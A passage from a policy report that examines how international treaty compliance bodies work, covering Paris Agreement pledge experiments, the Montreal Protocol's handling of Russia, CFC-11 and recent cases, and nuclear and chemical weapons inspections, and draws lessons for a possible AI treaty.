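If the enforcement account is right, a fine for breaking pledges should help. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, tested this with 371 participants from a Singapore university. Participants played in groups of three and chose how much to produce in each of 18 rounds. Producing more earned a player more money but raised everyone's risk of a disaster that would wipe out their earnings for that round. The group did best if each player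 produced 19.2 units, but self-interested players would produce 25.8.

After three ordinary rounds, some groups could make pledges. Players proposed limits for themselves, voted on the whole set of limits, and then decided individually whether to join. In some of these groups, members paid a penalty for every unit above their pledge. Half of the versions of the game also had peer evaluation, in which players awarded each other reputation points and the winner had a tree planted in their name.

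| Version | Average production | Joined | Members pledging a cut | Kept pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges | 23.5 | – | – | – |
| Peer evaluation only | 23.2 | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and peer evaluation | 23.5 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and penalties | 24.0 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| All three | 23.6 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

None of the additions reduced production. Most players kept their pledges, but most of those pledges allowed them to produce at least as much as before. The penalty was high enough to bring production down to the best level for the group if everyone joined and pledged enough, but players could avoid it by pledging little or staying out. Similarly, a penalty for breaking pledges does little if each state can choose a pledge it was going to keep anyway.

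Peer evaluation may even have made players more cautious. When there were no penalties, the share of members pledging a cut fell from 33 to 16 per cent with peer evaluation, though this difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Players gave fewer reputation points to those who produced more, but losing points did not lead anyone to produce less afterwards.

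### Whether foreign criticism moves voters

Unlike players in these games, governments have to worry about voters. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (Tingley and Tomz, 2022) reports surveys of American adults that described a future in which the United States had promised under the Agreement to cut emissions by 25 per cent. The surveys randomly varied what the government then did and whether "many countries" said it should be ashamed. The main survey had 2,884 respondents.

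| What the government did | Approval without criticism | Approval with criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, a government that kept its whole promise was only 9 points more popular than one that cut emissions by just 5 per cent. If other countries criticised it only when it fell short, the gap grew to about 30 points. But criticism also reduced the gain in approval from making the 5 per cent cut instead of doing nothing, from 47 points to 26. A government that could not manage the full cut would therefore have less reason to make a small one.

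Governments can also soften the effect of criticism by responding to it. When the government apologised and promised to do more, criticism of the small cut reduced approval by 8 points instead of 22. Telling other countries not to meddle helped much less. An apology might not work twice, so reviewers would need to check later whether the government had kept its new promise. Criticism from allies had about the same effect as criticism from other countries. Democrats reacted more strongly than Republicans.

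Dannenberg and colleagues (2023) asked more than 800 diplomats and scientists registered for UN climate talks how effective they expected shaming to be. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, 57 per cent expected it to substantially affect climate policy in their own country. These respondents tended to come from democracies with strong institutions, public concern about the climate and ambitious pledges, especially in Europe. The study found that shaming would probably work least well in countries without strong democratic institutions, including China. If the experts are right, shaming mostly helps keep governments that are already willing to act from falling short of their pledges.

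### What games and surveys leave out

A student can give up a chip in seconds, but a government that promises to close coal plants has to spend years winning over legislators, companies and workers. The German students also played for real only once, so they couldn't respond to a bad grade by doing better in the next cycle, as governments are supposed to do under the Paris Agreement. The students could see exactly what everyone had given, whereas governments state their targets in different ways. Some promise a total level of emissions, and others promise a reduction from what they would otherwise have emitted.

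Tingley and Tomz told respondents about the foreign criticism, but many real voters would never hear of it. Those who did might still vote on other issues. The experts know their governments well, but they may overrate a process they take part in, as may the diplomats in Carraro's survey.

Experiments on real governments are rare, but in one randomised trial, researchers made some Chinese city governments more open about pollution. *Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality* reports that monitored companies in those cities committed 37 per cent fewer emissions violations than those in the other cities, and that fine-particle pollution was 9.6 per cent lower. This is stronger evidence that openness works than any laboratory game provides. But Chinese cities answer to higher levels of government that can discipline them, whereas states answer to no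 such authority.

### The record to late 2026

New pledges were due in February 2025. CGTN (2025) reported that only 64 parties, accounting for about 30 per cent of global emissions, had submitted one by the end of September. The committee opened 208 cases that year over missing pledges and reports, sometimes more than one for the same country. Another 75 pledges arrived by late March 2026. By 18 November, 167 of the 194 parties had submitted one, according to a draft decision in the COP 31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026).

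The UNFCCC credits the committee's work for the pledges that arrived by March. The committee's letters may well have helped, but governments were also preparing for the November 2025 climate conference. The committee opened cases against late parties generally, so there is no similar group without cases to compare them with.

Twelve countries had not answered any of the committee's letters by July 2026. According to PAICC's own *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026), members disagreed about whether to name these countries and put off the decision until at least September. Anyone can check a public registry for missing pledges, but the committee has not disclosed which governments ignored its letters, so it is hard to shame them for not replying.

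Countries' first transparency reports were due at the end of 2024. By July 2026, 105 of the 119 countries required to report had done so. The least developed countries and small island states can choose when to report, and 28 of them had also reported. By November, experts had completed 112 reviews, but only 80 countries had reached the stage where other governments question them. The second reports were due on 31 December, which meant that many countries would have to write theirs before other governments had questioned them about the first.

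Publishing the information may not be enough either. Gupta and van Deursen (2025) warn in *Making transparent the accountability deficit in the global climate regime* that even when reports reveal something politically important, others may not use it to hold the government to account.

The latest pledges did little to reduce expected warming. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) estimates that the world would warm by 2.6°C by 2100 if governments met their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same estimate as before the latest pledges. Current policies would lead to 2.7°C. A UN report in October found that the pledges would cut emissions by 6 per cent by 2035, compared with the roughly 60 per cent needed to limit warming to 1.5°C (Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*).

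The UN's estimate was lower than the previous year's because the United States had left the Agreement. It had left once before, under President Trump's first administration, and rejoined under President Biden. The committee can write to a member that is late with its pledge, but it has no authority over a country that has withdrawn.

Defenders of the Agreement can point to a longer-term fall in projected warming. The draft decision noted that some projections made before 2015 were above 4°C. The falling cost of renewable energy deserves part of the credit for the improvement, and the Agreement may too. The conference in Antalya never adopted the draft. The European Union, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected the final version, which Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes as lacking clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya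 pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that governments also failed to agree on guidance about the features of national pledges, which might have made the pledges easier to compare.

Pushing governments to promise more could also backfire. *The Paris Agreement's inherent tension between ambition and compliance* (2023) warns that social pressure might lead countries to make pledges they are unwilling or unable to keep. If many countries failed to keep their pledges, confidence in the whole Agreement could suffer.

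### Voluntary national pledges on AI

National AI pledges would probably follow a similar pattern. Most governments would eventually submit something, and many would keep their pledges because they had promised little. For example, a country that already had an AI safety institute might pledge to maintain it.

AI pledges would also be harder to compare than climate pledges. Climate reviewers can convert most targets into tonnes of carbon dioxide, and outside groups can estimate a country's emissions from its energy use, but AI risk has no such unit. Reviewers could not grade a pledge to "promote trustworthy AI". They could check a pledge to test, before release, every model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power, but only if they had access to the developers' records.

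A five-year cycle would suit AI even less than the human rights committees' four-year one, especially if pledges came late. Forty-five countries had still not submitted their climate pledges 17 months after the deadline. Governments could pledge every year, but the Paris reviewers are already struggling to keep up with reports that come every two years.

Pledges are more promising where a country benefits from its own efforts. If a government tests the software in its welfare offices, its own citizens gain even if no other country does the same. Public comparison with other countries could then lead a minister to give this testing higher priority, especially in a democracy that already cares about the issue.

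Holding back from building a more powerful model is closer to giving up an expensive chip, because the country bears the loss and others share the safety. Only a few countries could build the most advanced models, and a small group might cooperate more easily than 194 parties. But a single country that raced ahead could discourage the rest, as the players who kept their chips did in the German experiment.

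## Help and conditional money: the Montreal Protocol's committee

The Montreal Protocol leaves governments much less choice than the Paris Agreement does. It lists chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and sets deadlines for members to cut their production and consumption of them. Wealthier countries had to give up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main group, by January 1996, and developing countries had until 2010. Members later agreed to limit two families of substitutes: hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage ozone but do warm the climate.

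Countries also have material reasons to join. The treaty's Multilateral Fund covers developing countries' extra costs of complying, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with a country outside the treaty, unless that country shows that it keeps to the limits anyway. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, attributes the high membership among developing countries mainly to the fund and the trade ban. The treaty's review committee has therefore never had to rely on questions and publicity alone.

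### From a report to a decision

The Implementation Committee consists of ten governments from different regions, elected for two-year terms. It publishes a report after each meeting but does not let campaign groups attend. When one asked to attend in 1995, the committee refused because it feared diplomats would speak less frankly.

A case can begin when another member or the treaty's secretariat raises a concern, or when a government reports itself (Werksman 1996, *Compliance and Transition*). In the early years, every case about limits on the chemicals began with a government reporting itself. These governments wanted advice and, in many cases, money.

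The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) describes a recent case involving Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a Caribbean country that depends on tourism and has a growing need for cooling. The country reported HFC consumption for 2024 with the warming effect of 45,975 tonnes of carbon dioxide, above its limit of 25,280 tonnes. The government offered a plan to return to compliance by 2035. The committee and the other parties rejected that date as too late, and the parties formally declared the country in non-compliance.

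The government then wrote a new plan with help from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). It set import quotas, promised training for technicians and moved the date forward to 2027. The government had already cut imports enough to meet the limit in 2025, but the cut made existing equipment hard to service, so the government raised the quota again for 2026. In July 2026, the committee sent a draft decision on the plan to the Meeting of the Parties, where every member has a seat.

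The committee can only recommend. The Meeting of the Parties decides, and up to 1996 it had never departed far from the committee's advice. It has an agreed list of possible responses:

- assistance, including money, technology, training and help with collecting data
- cautions
- suspension of specific rights and privileges under the treaty, such as trade or access to funding.

The committee therefore does not impose penalties itself, but it advises a body that can, and governments know this when they answer the committee's questions.

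The list starts with assistance because members would only damage the ozone layer further if they answered one country's CFC production by making more CFCs themselves. Handl's *Compliance Control Mechanisms and International Environmental Obligations* describes the procedure as forward-looking, since it aims more to bring the country back into compliance than to label it a defaulter.

Politics also kept the committee weak. Norway and some others wanted a tougher procedure, but countries that doubted they could meet the strict limits resisted it. The United States proposed an elaborate procedure in 1987 but became less keen once there was a fund to pay into, because it did not want to be found in breach over its contributions.

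### Missing figures and the threat to Mauritania

At first, the committee dealt mostly with governments that had not reported how much of the chemicals they made, imported and exported. The most important figures were those for the baseline years, which are used to calculate a country's limits under the treaty. In 16 cases, the committee invited a government that had persistently failed to report to explain why. Victor found that four did not cooperate, and that half of those questioned brought some data to the meeting or sent it shortly before.

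The timing suggests that the invitation worked as a deadline, because an official who had to face ten governments on a fixed date had a reason to finish the job. But these were small tasks, and the committee had much less success where the figures were hard to collect. Victor thinks the Multilateral Fund did far more than the committee to improve reporting in developing countries, because it paid people to gather the data.

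The fund also allowed the committee to threaten to withhold money. In 1994, the parties decided to cut off funding to countries that still had not reported their baseline figures a year after the fund approved their national programmes. Mauritania had a programme, run by France, but had not answered repeated letters. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1995), the committee recommended in late November 1995 that Mauritania get no more assistance until it sent the data. The figures arrived within days, before the parties had adopted the recommendation.

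This is only one case, but it is good evidence that the threat worked, because letters asking for the same figures had failed. Mauritania wanted the money and could easily satisfy the committee. The threat is useless against a country that receives nothing from the fund, and several industrialised countries were also late with their annual reports. Victor warns that cutting off funds too often could lead countries to make the chemicals outside the treaty.

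Reporting has since become almost complete. In 1995, about half the members had not sent their figures for 1993. By July 2026, every member had reported for every year up to 2023, and only Armenia's report for 2024 was missing. Decades of reminders, training and paid staff probably all contributed. But complete figures can still be wrong, and in the period Victor studied, neither the secretariat nor any government formally challenged a figure's accuracy.

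### Russia's missed deadline

Russia was a much harder case. It had inherited most of the Soviet Union's CFC industry and supplied many of its neighbours. In May 1995, Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine warned that they might miss the January 1996 deadline. Russia wanted the Meeting of the Parties to give it more time, but the committee treated the warning as a self-report and opened a case.

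Russia argued that the collapse of the Soviet Union was an event beyond its control that the law had to take into account. It asked for a four-year grace period and foreign aid. The committee's president replied that neither the committee nor the parties could formally grant extra time. Russia was one of the committee's ten members, so the other nine met without it to discuss their recommendation. The parties adopted the recommendation in December 1995, although Russia objected and demanded a vote.

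Under the terms in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, Russia had to report each year on its progress, including its trade in the chemicals. If a question arose about its reports or actions, foreign aid was to depend on Russia settling the matter with the committee. The Multilateral Fund pays only for countries the treaty classes as developing, which Russia was not, so the money came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a separate international fund for environmental projects. The GEF released the money in stages and asked for the committee's opinion along the way.

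Exposure helped the committee get information, but it was not enough on its own. Russia ignored repeated requests for its baseline figures, even when the committee offered to accept estimates. It supplied the full figures only when the committee needed them to approve Russia's plan, and by then the GEF was waiting for that approval.

The limits on Russia's trade were vague. The parties allowed Russia to export to some former Soviet states as long as those states did not resell the chemicals. They implied that it could not sell to other industrialised countries, and did not mention developing countries. Werksman doubts whether these limits amounted to a ban. Russia nevertheless told the committee in early 1996 that it was restricting exports. The general rule against trade with countries outside the treaty may have mattered more, since Russia would have lost potentially lucrative markets in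 developing countries if it had left.

Foreign money had mixed results at first. The GEF set aside $60 million, mainly to help factories that used CFCs in aerosols and refrigerators switch to other chemicals. The World Bank's *Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project* (1999) reported that Russian consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen from 70,000 tonnes in 1990 to under 10,000 in 1998. By then the project had eliminated only about 2,500 tonnes of annual use, or roughly 4 per cent of that fall. Much of the rest came from the collapse of Russian industry, which Russia gave as its reason for meeting its limits up to 1995.

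Production then started to rise again. The World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004) gives output of 14,196 tonnes in 1998 and 28,975 tonnes in 2000, weighted by the harm each chemical does to ozone. The parties noted in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17* that Russia had missed its agreed targets for both 1999 and 2000. After five years of questions, progress reports and grants to factories that used CFCs, CFC output had doubled in two years. The factories had little reason to switch while cheap CFCs were on sale.

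The World Bank therefore arranged to pay the seven producers to close. Ten countries and the GEF provided about $26 million. The producers were to get 30 per cent when all of them had signed agreements, and the other 70 per cent after independent checks that the plants had closed for good.

Splitting the payment made cheating less attractive. Suppose a plant is worth $5 million to its owner if it keeps running, and the owner is offered $8 million to close it. If the owner gets everything on signing, taking the money and staying open is worth $13 million, while closing is worth $8 million. If only 30 per cent comes on signing, staying open is worth $2.4 million plus $5 million, or $7.4 million, which is less than the $8 million for closing. After the final payment, the owner would gain by reopening, so the closure has to be permanent. According to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting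 substances*, the World Bank planned to monitor the sites for another five years.

Russia stopped making CFCs on 20 December 2000, almost five years late. The payments were not the only cause, because a government ban on production was also due to take effect that year. The World Bank was also evaluating its own project. But the treaty's original deadline had not stopped the producers, who were still increasing output in the year they closed. The committee's main contribution was to tell the funders whether Russia's plans were good enough to pay for.

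### Finding hidden emissions of CFC-11

Russia admitted that it would miss its deadline, but a later breach did not appear in any country's figures. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, was disappearing from the air more slowly than it should have been, given that members had reported almost no production since 2006.

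Natural processes destroy about 2 per cent of the CFC-11 in the air each year. If the air held 100 units at the start of a year and 99 at the end, about one unit must have been added. Some emissions were expected, because old foam and refrigerators leak. But Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, an increase of roughly a quarter. The most likely explanation was unreported new production.

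In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the chemical. The Chinese government stepped up inspections and closed illegal producers. By 2019, global emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase.

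The rapid fall after years of increase is good evidence that exposure led to action. However, the exposure came from scientists and campaigners, because the committee works mainly from national reports. Those responsible also seem to have been private companies breaking Chinese law. The government could close their plants without losing much, and would have had much more reason to resist if it had run them itself.

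Scientists could trace the gas to eastern China because monitoring stations were nearby. They never located the source of the rest of the increase, and large parts of the world still have no suitable station. In 2026, the Multilateral Fund's executive committee set aside $9.25 million for three pilot monitoring projects and $1.8 million to support three other planned stations.

### Recent cases and the first suspension

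Many apparent breaches turn out to be mistakes in the data. When the committee considered earlier suspected cases in July 2026, six countries had since corrected their figures, and two more were within their limits after their baselines were revised. The table shows one of those corrections, Zambia's, and four other outcomes.

| Country | Reported consumption as a share of the limit | What the committee or the parties did | Position in July 2026 |
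|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia | 123% (HFCs) | Asked for an explanation | Within its limit after correcting double counting |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 182% (HFCs) | Rejected a plan lasting until 2035 | New plan to comply by 2027 |
| Tajikistan | 108% (HFCs) | Asked for a plan by March 2026 | No plan, and apparently over the limit for a second year |
| Israel | 271% (HCFCs) | Asked for a plan | Well below its limit in 2025 |
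| North Korea | Over the limit in 2024 (HCFCs) | Suspended its HCFC trade | No figures for 2025 |

Israel had itself reported that it exceeded its HCFC limit. During the war that began in 2023, its government lifted import limits on HCFCs for defence and medical equipment. It did so because it chose to put other needs first, not because it lacked skills. Israel gave the committee an explanation and a plan, but it had already predicted that the excess would be temporary, so the committee may have made little difference.

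The parties first used the most serious response on the list in November 2025, when they suspended North Korea's trade in HCFCs with other members after several cautions. North Korea had promised to return to compliance by 2023, and kept to its plan in 2020 and 2022 but not in 2021, 2023 or 2024. It called the suspension wholly unacceptable and said its plan had always depended on equipment and technology that it never received. It later blamed United Nations sanctions, and UNEP confirmed that the sanctions had stopped UNEP's earlier projects there.

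The suspension had little trade to stop. No member had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021, and only a few had reported small imports from it in 2025. By July 2026, the committee was again looking for ways to help, including an online workshop and a new plan that would take the sanctions into account. The case is weak evidence on whether a serious penalty would work, since North Korea had almost nothing left to lose.

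Money does not prevent every breach either. EIA (2025) found that 14 of the 122 countries with suitable data had HFC consumption above their baselines. Eight of the 14 already had plans approved by the Multilateral Fund.

The committee also depends on cooperation between governments. Five of its ten seats stayed empty until July 2026 because eastern European countries could not agree on a candidate. They eventually settled on Azerbaijan, and the parties filled all five seats without a vote, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026).

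### Help, threats and payment

The managerial account explains most of the committee's routine work. Zambia had counted some chemicals twice, and many developing countries could not report until someone paid for staff. A fine would not have helped in either case. Self-reporting also fits this account, because a government is more willing to admit a problem if it expects advice and money.

Supporters of the enforcement account can point to Mauritania, where a threat to funding succeeded after letters had failed. They can also point to the ban on trade with countries outside the treaty, which gave countries a reason to join and made leaving costly. A country that stays mainly to keep its markets may look cooperative in front of the committee, but its cooperation is partly due to the trade rule.

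The closure of Russia's CFC plants does not fit either account neatly. The producers understood the rule and were able to stop, so training would have done little. But nobody had to penalize them either. Foreign governments paid them enough to make closing more profitable than continuing, and withheld most of the money until the plants had closed. Downs would call this enforcement, because a company that cheated would lose a promised benefit. But it is much easier to persuade a government to accept such an offer than a penalty.

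Victor concluded that the committee's direct influence was clear only where countries could comply fairly easily. The later cases mostly support him. The committee's questions uncovered mistakes and sped up simple tasks, but difficult changes required money, trade pressure or action by the country's own government. The committee did make the money more effective, because funders could rely on its judgement of whether a country had a serious plan.

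The treaty never had to force a leading power to give up something it badly wanted. Most wealthy countries passed laws that ended their use of the main chemicals faster than the treaty required. The committee also avoided the most sensitive dispute among them, over whether contributions to the Multilateral Fund were compulsory. Its record therefore comes mainly from dealing with countries that were poorer, smaller or in economic trouble.

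### Which of these conditions AI has

A limited number of companies made the chemicals controlled by the ozone treaty, so governments could find the plants and pay to close them. Similarly, only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models. But most of them are in the United States and China, which do not need foreign money and would be hard to influence with it. A large AI company could also be worth far more than the $26 million paid to close Russia's plants.

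Substitutes made it possible to ban CFCs without giving up refrigerators. A welfare office can likewise replace a faulty AI system with a safer one, or go back to having officials make the decisions. But no substitute would give a government the military or economic advantage it wants from a more powerful model. An AI treaty would mean a real loss for such a government, as the Montreal Protocol would have for Russia's CFC producers if nobody had paid them.

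AI has no equivalent of the Multilateral Fund. Such a fund could pay for engineers in countries that cannot test the AI systems their public agencies use, and could hold back part of the money until those countries produced adequate assessments. Mauritania's response suggests that this could work where the task is cheap and the government wants the money. The fund would need someone to check the assessments, because a government could easily write a poor one to collect the payment.

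Members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out, because few companies can make the chips. This would put more pressure on countries that import their chips than on a country that could make its own. AI models are harder to control than chemicals, because someone can copy a model and send it abroad as a file.

Scientists could also check compliance with the ozone treaty through atmospheric measurements that no government could alter. CFC-11 spreads around the world, so they could detect emissions without entering a factory. Training an AI model uses a lot of electricity and many chips, but it releases nothing that a distant station could use to identify the model.

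Even if a payment persuaded a company to stop training a dangerous model, the halt would be harder to make permanent than Russia's halt to CFC production. Once Russia had dismantled its CFC plants, it would have had to build new ones to restart production. The company could keep its chips for other work and later use them to resume training, so the funders would have to keep paying and checking, or pay for the chips to be removed.

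## Arms control inspection and what follows a finding

Scientists noticed the hidden CFC-11 because the gas drifted past their monitoring stations. Few weapons can be detected that way, so many arms control treaties provide for inspections. But inspectors rarely have the power to respond to the breaches they find, so someone else usually has to.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-armed states and bars its other members from having nuclear weapons. Those members must accept safeguards, the IAEA's system for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

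The system starts with a government's declarations, which describe each nuclear plant and report how much material it holds. The plant keeps accounts of everything that enters and leaves. Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships out 90 kg, so it should have 510 kg left. If staff measure everything and find only 507 kg, someone may have stolen 3 kg, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. Inspectors compare the plant's accounts with those of the plants it trades with and take their own measurements.

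Seals and cameras save inspectors from having to remeasure everything at each visit. After checking a container, they close it with a seal that shows signs of tampering. Electronic seals also record every opening. A broken seal does not prove that anyone took material, so inspectors have to remeasure the contents.

These methods only cover material that the government has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret bomb programme while they were checking its declared material. The IAEA then developed an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths and analyse the dust, because traces can reveal what people have handled in a building. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states with full safeguards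 also had the protocol in force that year. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. In 61 others, it could conclude this only for the declared material.

The IAEA also sets targets for how much missing material inspectors should be able to detect, and how quickly. Its safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the type of uranium atom needed for a bomb. The target is hard to meet at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 per cent, 80 kg could go missing undetected.

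The time target depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The glossary estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that detection should take about as long as this conversion. An annual visit might therefore be enough for some low-enriched uranium but would come far too late for plutonium metal.

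### How many containers to check

Inspectors can rarely measure every container in a large store, so they pick some at random. Suppose a store has *N* containers and the government has secretly replaced the contents of *d* of them. If inspectors check *n* containers, they have a chance of about 1 − *n*/*N* of missing any particular false one, and about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d* of missing them all. If they are willing to accept a chance β of missing them all, the number to check is

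*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, use this formula in a method they describe as consistent with IAEA practice. With 100 containers, 10 of them false, and β at 0.1, *n* comes to 20.6, so inspectors would check 21. This gives them a 91.7 per cent chance of opening at least one false container, compared with the 90 per cent target, so the formula is slightly cautious. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that an exact calculation needs the same number of checks or up to three fewer, and in this example 20 would be enough.

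The number of containers a state would have to empty to steal 8 kg of plutonium depends on how much each one holds. The table shows how many of 100 containers inspectors would have to check in this scenario.

| Plutonium in each container | Containers the state must empty | Containers to check for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 1 | 90 |
| 4 kg | 2 | 69 |
| 1.6 kg | 5 | 37 |
| 0.8 kg | 10 | 21 |
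| 0.4 kg | 20 | 11 |

A state could instead take a little from every container. If each of the 100 containers holds 0.8 kg, taking a tenth from each also yields 8 kg. A quick test might miss such small losses, but since every container is now short, a single precise measurement could reveal the theft. Lu and colleagues therefore combine many quick checks with fewer, more precise ones.

Random checks are efficient because inspectors have a complete list of containers and the government cannot predict which ones they will choose. They do not protect against a store that is not on the list.

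### Missiles, chemical weapons and biological weapons

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles in under four years, while inspectors from the other side watched. Inspectors also lived beside some missile factories. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* describes how thirty Americans spent thirteen years at a plant in Votkinsk, Russia, checking that no truck left with a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

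Constant monitoring suited a treaty with two parties and a few large factories. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members and covers industries that use dangerous chemicals for ordinary purposes. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), routinely visits declared sites. It also oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, completed by July 2023.

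For undeclared sites, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, report that the other country cannot refuse and that the inspection can start within 12 hours of notification. But no member has ever requested one, despite several public accusations of cheating. An accuser may have to reveal how its spies learned about a site, and if the inspectors then find nothing, that embarrasses the accuser and makes the suspect look innocent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who observe that governments do not request these inspections when a great power protects the suspect, want unusual computing activity to trigger AI inspections automatically.

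The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned how large the programme was only after senior scientists began defecting in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

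Members later negotiated a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect companies' trade secrets. Inspections might not have exposed the Soviet programme, because a factory can use the same tanks to grow bacteria for vaccines or weapons. But they would have given other governments the right to enter the buildings, so Soviet officials would have had to hide the work from inspectors as well as satellites.

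### Who carries out inspections

The Alva Myrdal Centre, a research centre on nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University, keeps a database of arms control agreements. In 2026, several teams used it to study 99 inspection and monitoring provisions in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, reports that in two-country treaties the parties inspect each other under 58 of 61 provisions. In treaties with more members, 47 per cent of provisions assign this work to an international body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest this is because hundreds of countries would struggle to organise visits to one another, and because a government finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

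International bodies also carry out most inspections that test an accusation. They are responsible for 9 of the 13 provisions for such inspections, compared with 21 per cent of all provisions. They use remote monitoring, such as cameras that send pictures to headquarters, eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other.

Satellites and other national intelligence tools play a larger part in two-country treaties. All ten clauses in the data that forbid interference with these tools come from such treaties, including the INF Treaty. This makes sense because the United States and the Soviet Union had their own satellites, while most members of a global treaty do not.

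These figures describe the provisions in treaty texts, and the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments may never use such provisions. The treaties with inspections are also a select group. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) analysed 128 agreements going back to 1817 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons those agreements regulated had no oversight.

### North Korea

North Korea's case shows how well inspectors can detect a false declaration. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel, once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the plant, and laboratories dated the separation from the material's radioactive decay. The results indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it admitted. American satellite photographs showed two sites where it seemed to be hiding the waste.

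The IAEA's demand to see both sites led North Korea to threaten in 1993 to leave the treaty. The agency's board found North Korea in breach and referred the case to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind all UN members. The Council called on North Korea to cooperate but did not impose sanctions, which China, a veto holder, opposed.

North Korea kept the sites closed despite the finding and the Council's request. It changed its behaviour because of a mixture of threats and offers from the United States. In 1994, American officials prepared sanctions and considered bombing the reactor. Former president Jimmy Carter then visited North Korea, and the two governments made a deal that October. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed to watch the frozen plants, which did not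 restart for eight years.

In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on enriched uranium, another route to a bomb, and stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty within weeks. The Security Council imposed sanctions only in 2006, after the country had begun testing missiles and nuclear weapons. By then, the Council had to persuade North Korea to give up a bomb it already had, which is much harder than persuading a government not to build one. Repeated rounds of sanctions have not succeeded.

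### Iran

In 2002 an exiled opposition group, rather than inspectors, first revealed two secret nuclear sites in Iran. Inspectors then visited, confirmed that Iran had hidden nuclear work for years, and found that it had broken its safeguards obligations. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) stresses that the IAEA cannot itself punish a country. Its board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, which started imposing sanctions that December.

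Neither the reports nor the early sanctions stopped the programme. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in 2006 and about 19,000 by 2013. Meanwhile, the United States and the European Union added much heavier sanctions on Iran's banks and oil. In 2015 Iran agreed to give up about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium, remove two-thirds of its centrifuges and accept closer inspection. Other countries lifted many of their sanctions in return.

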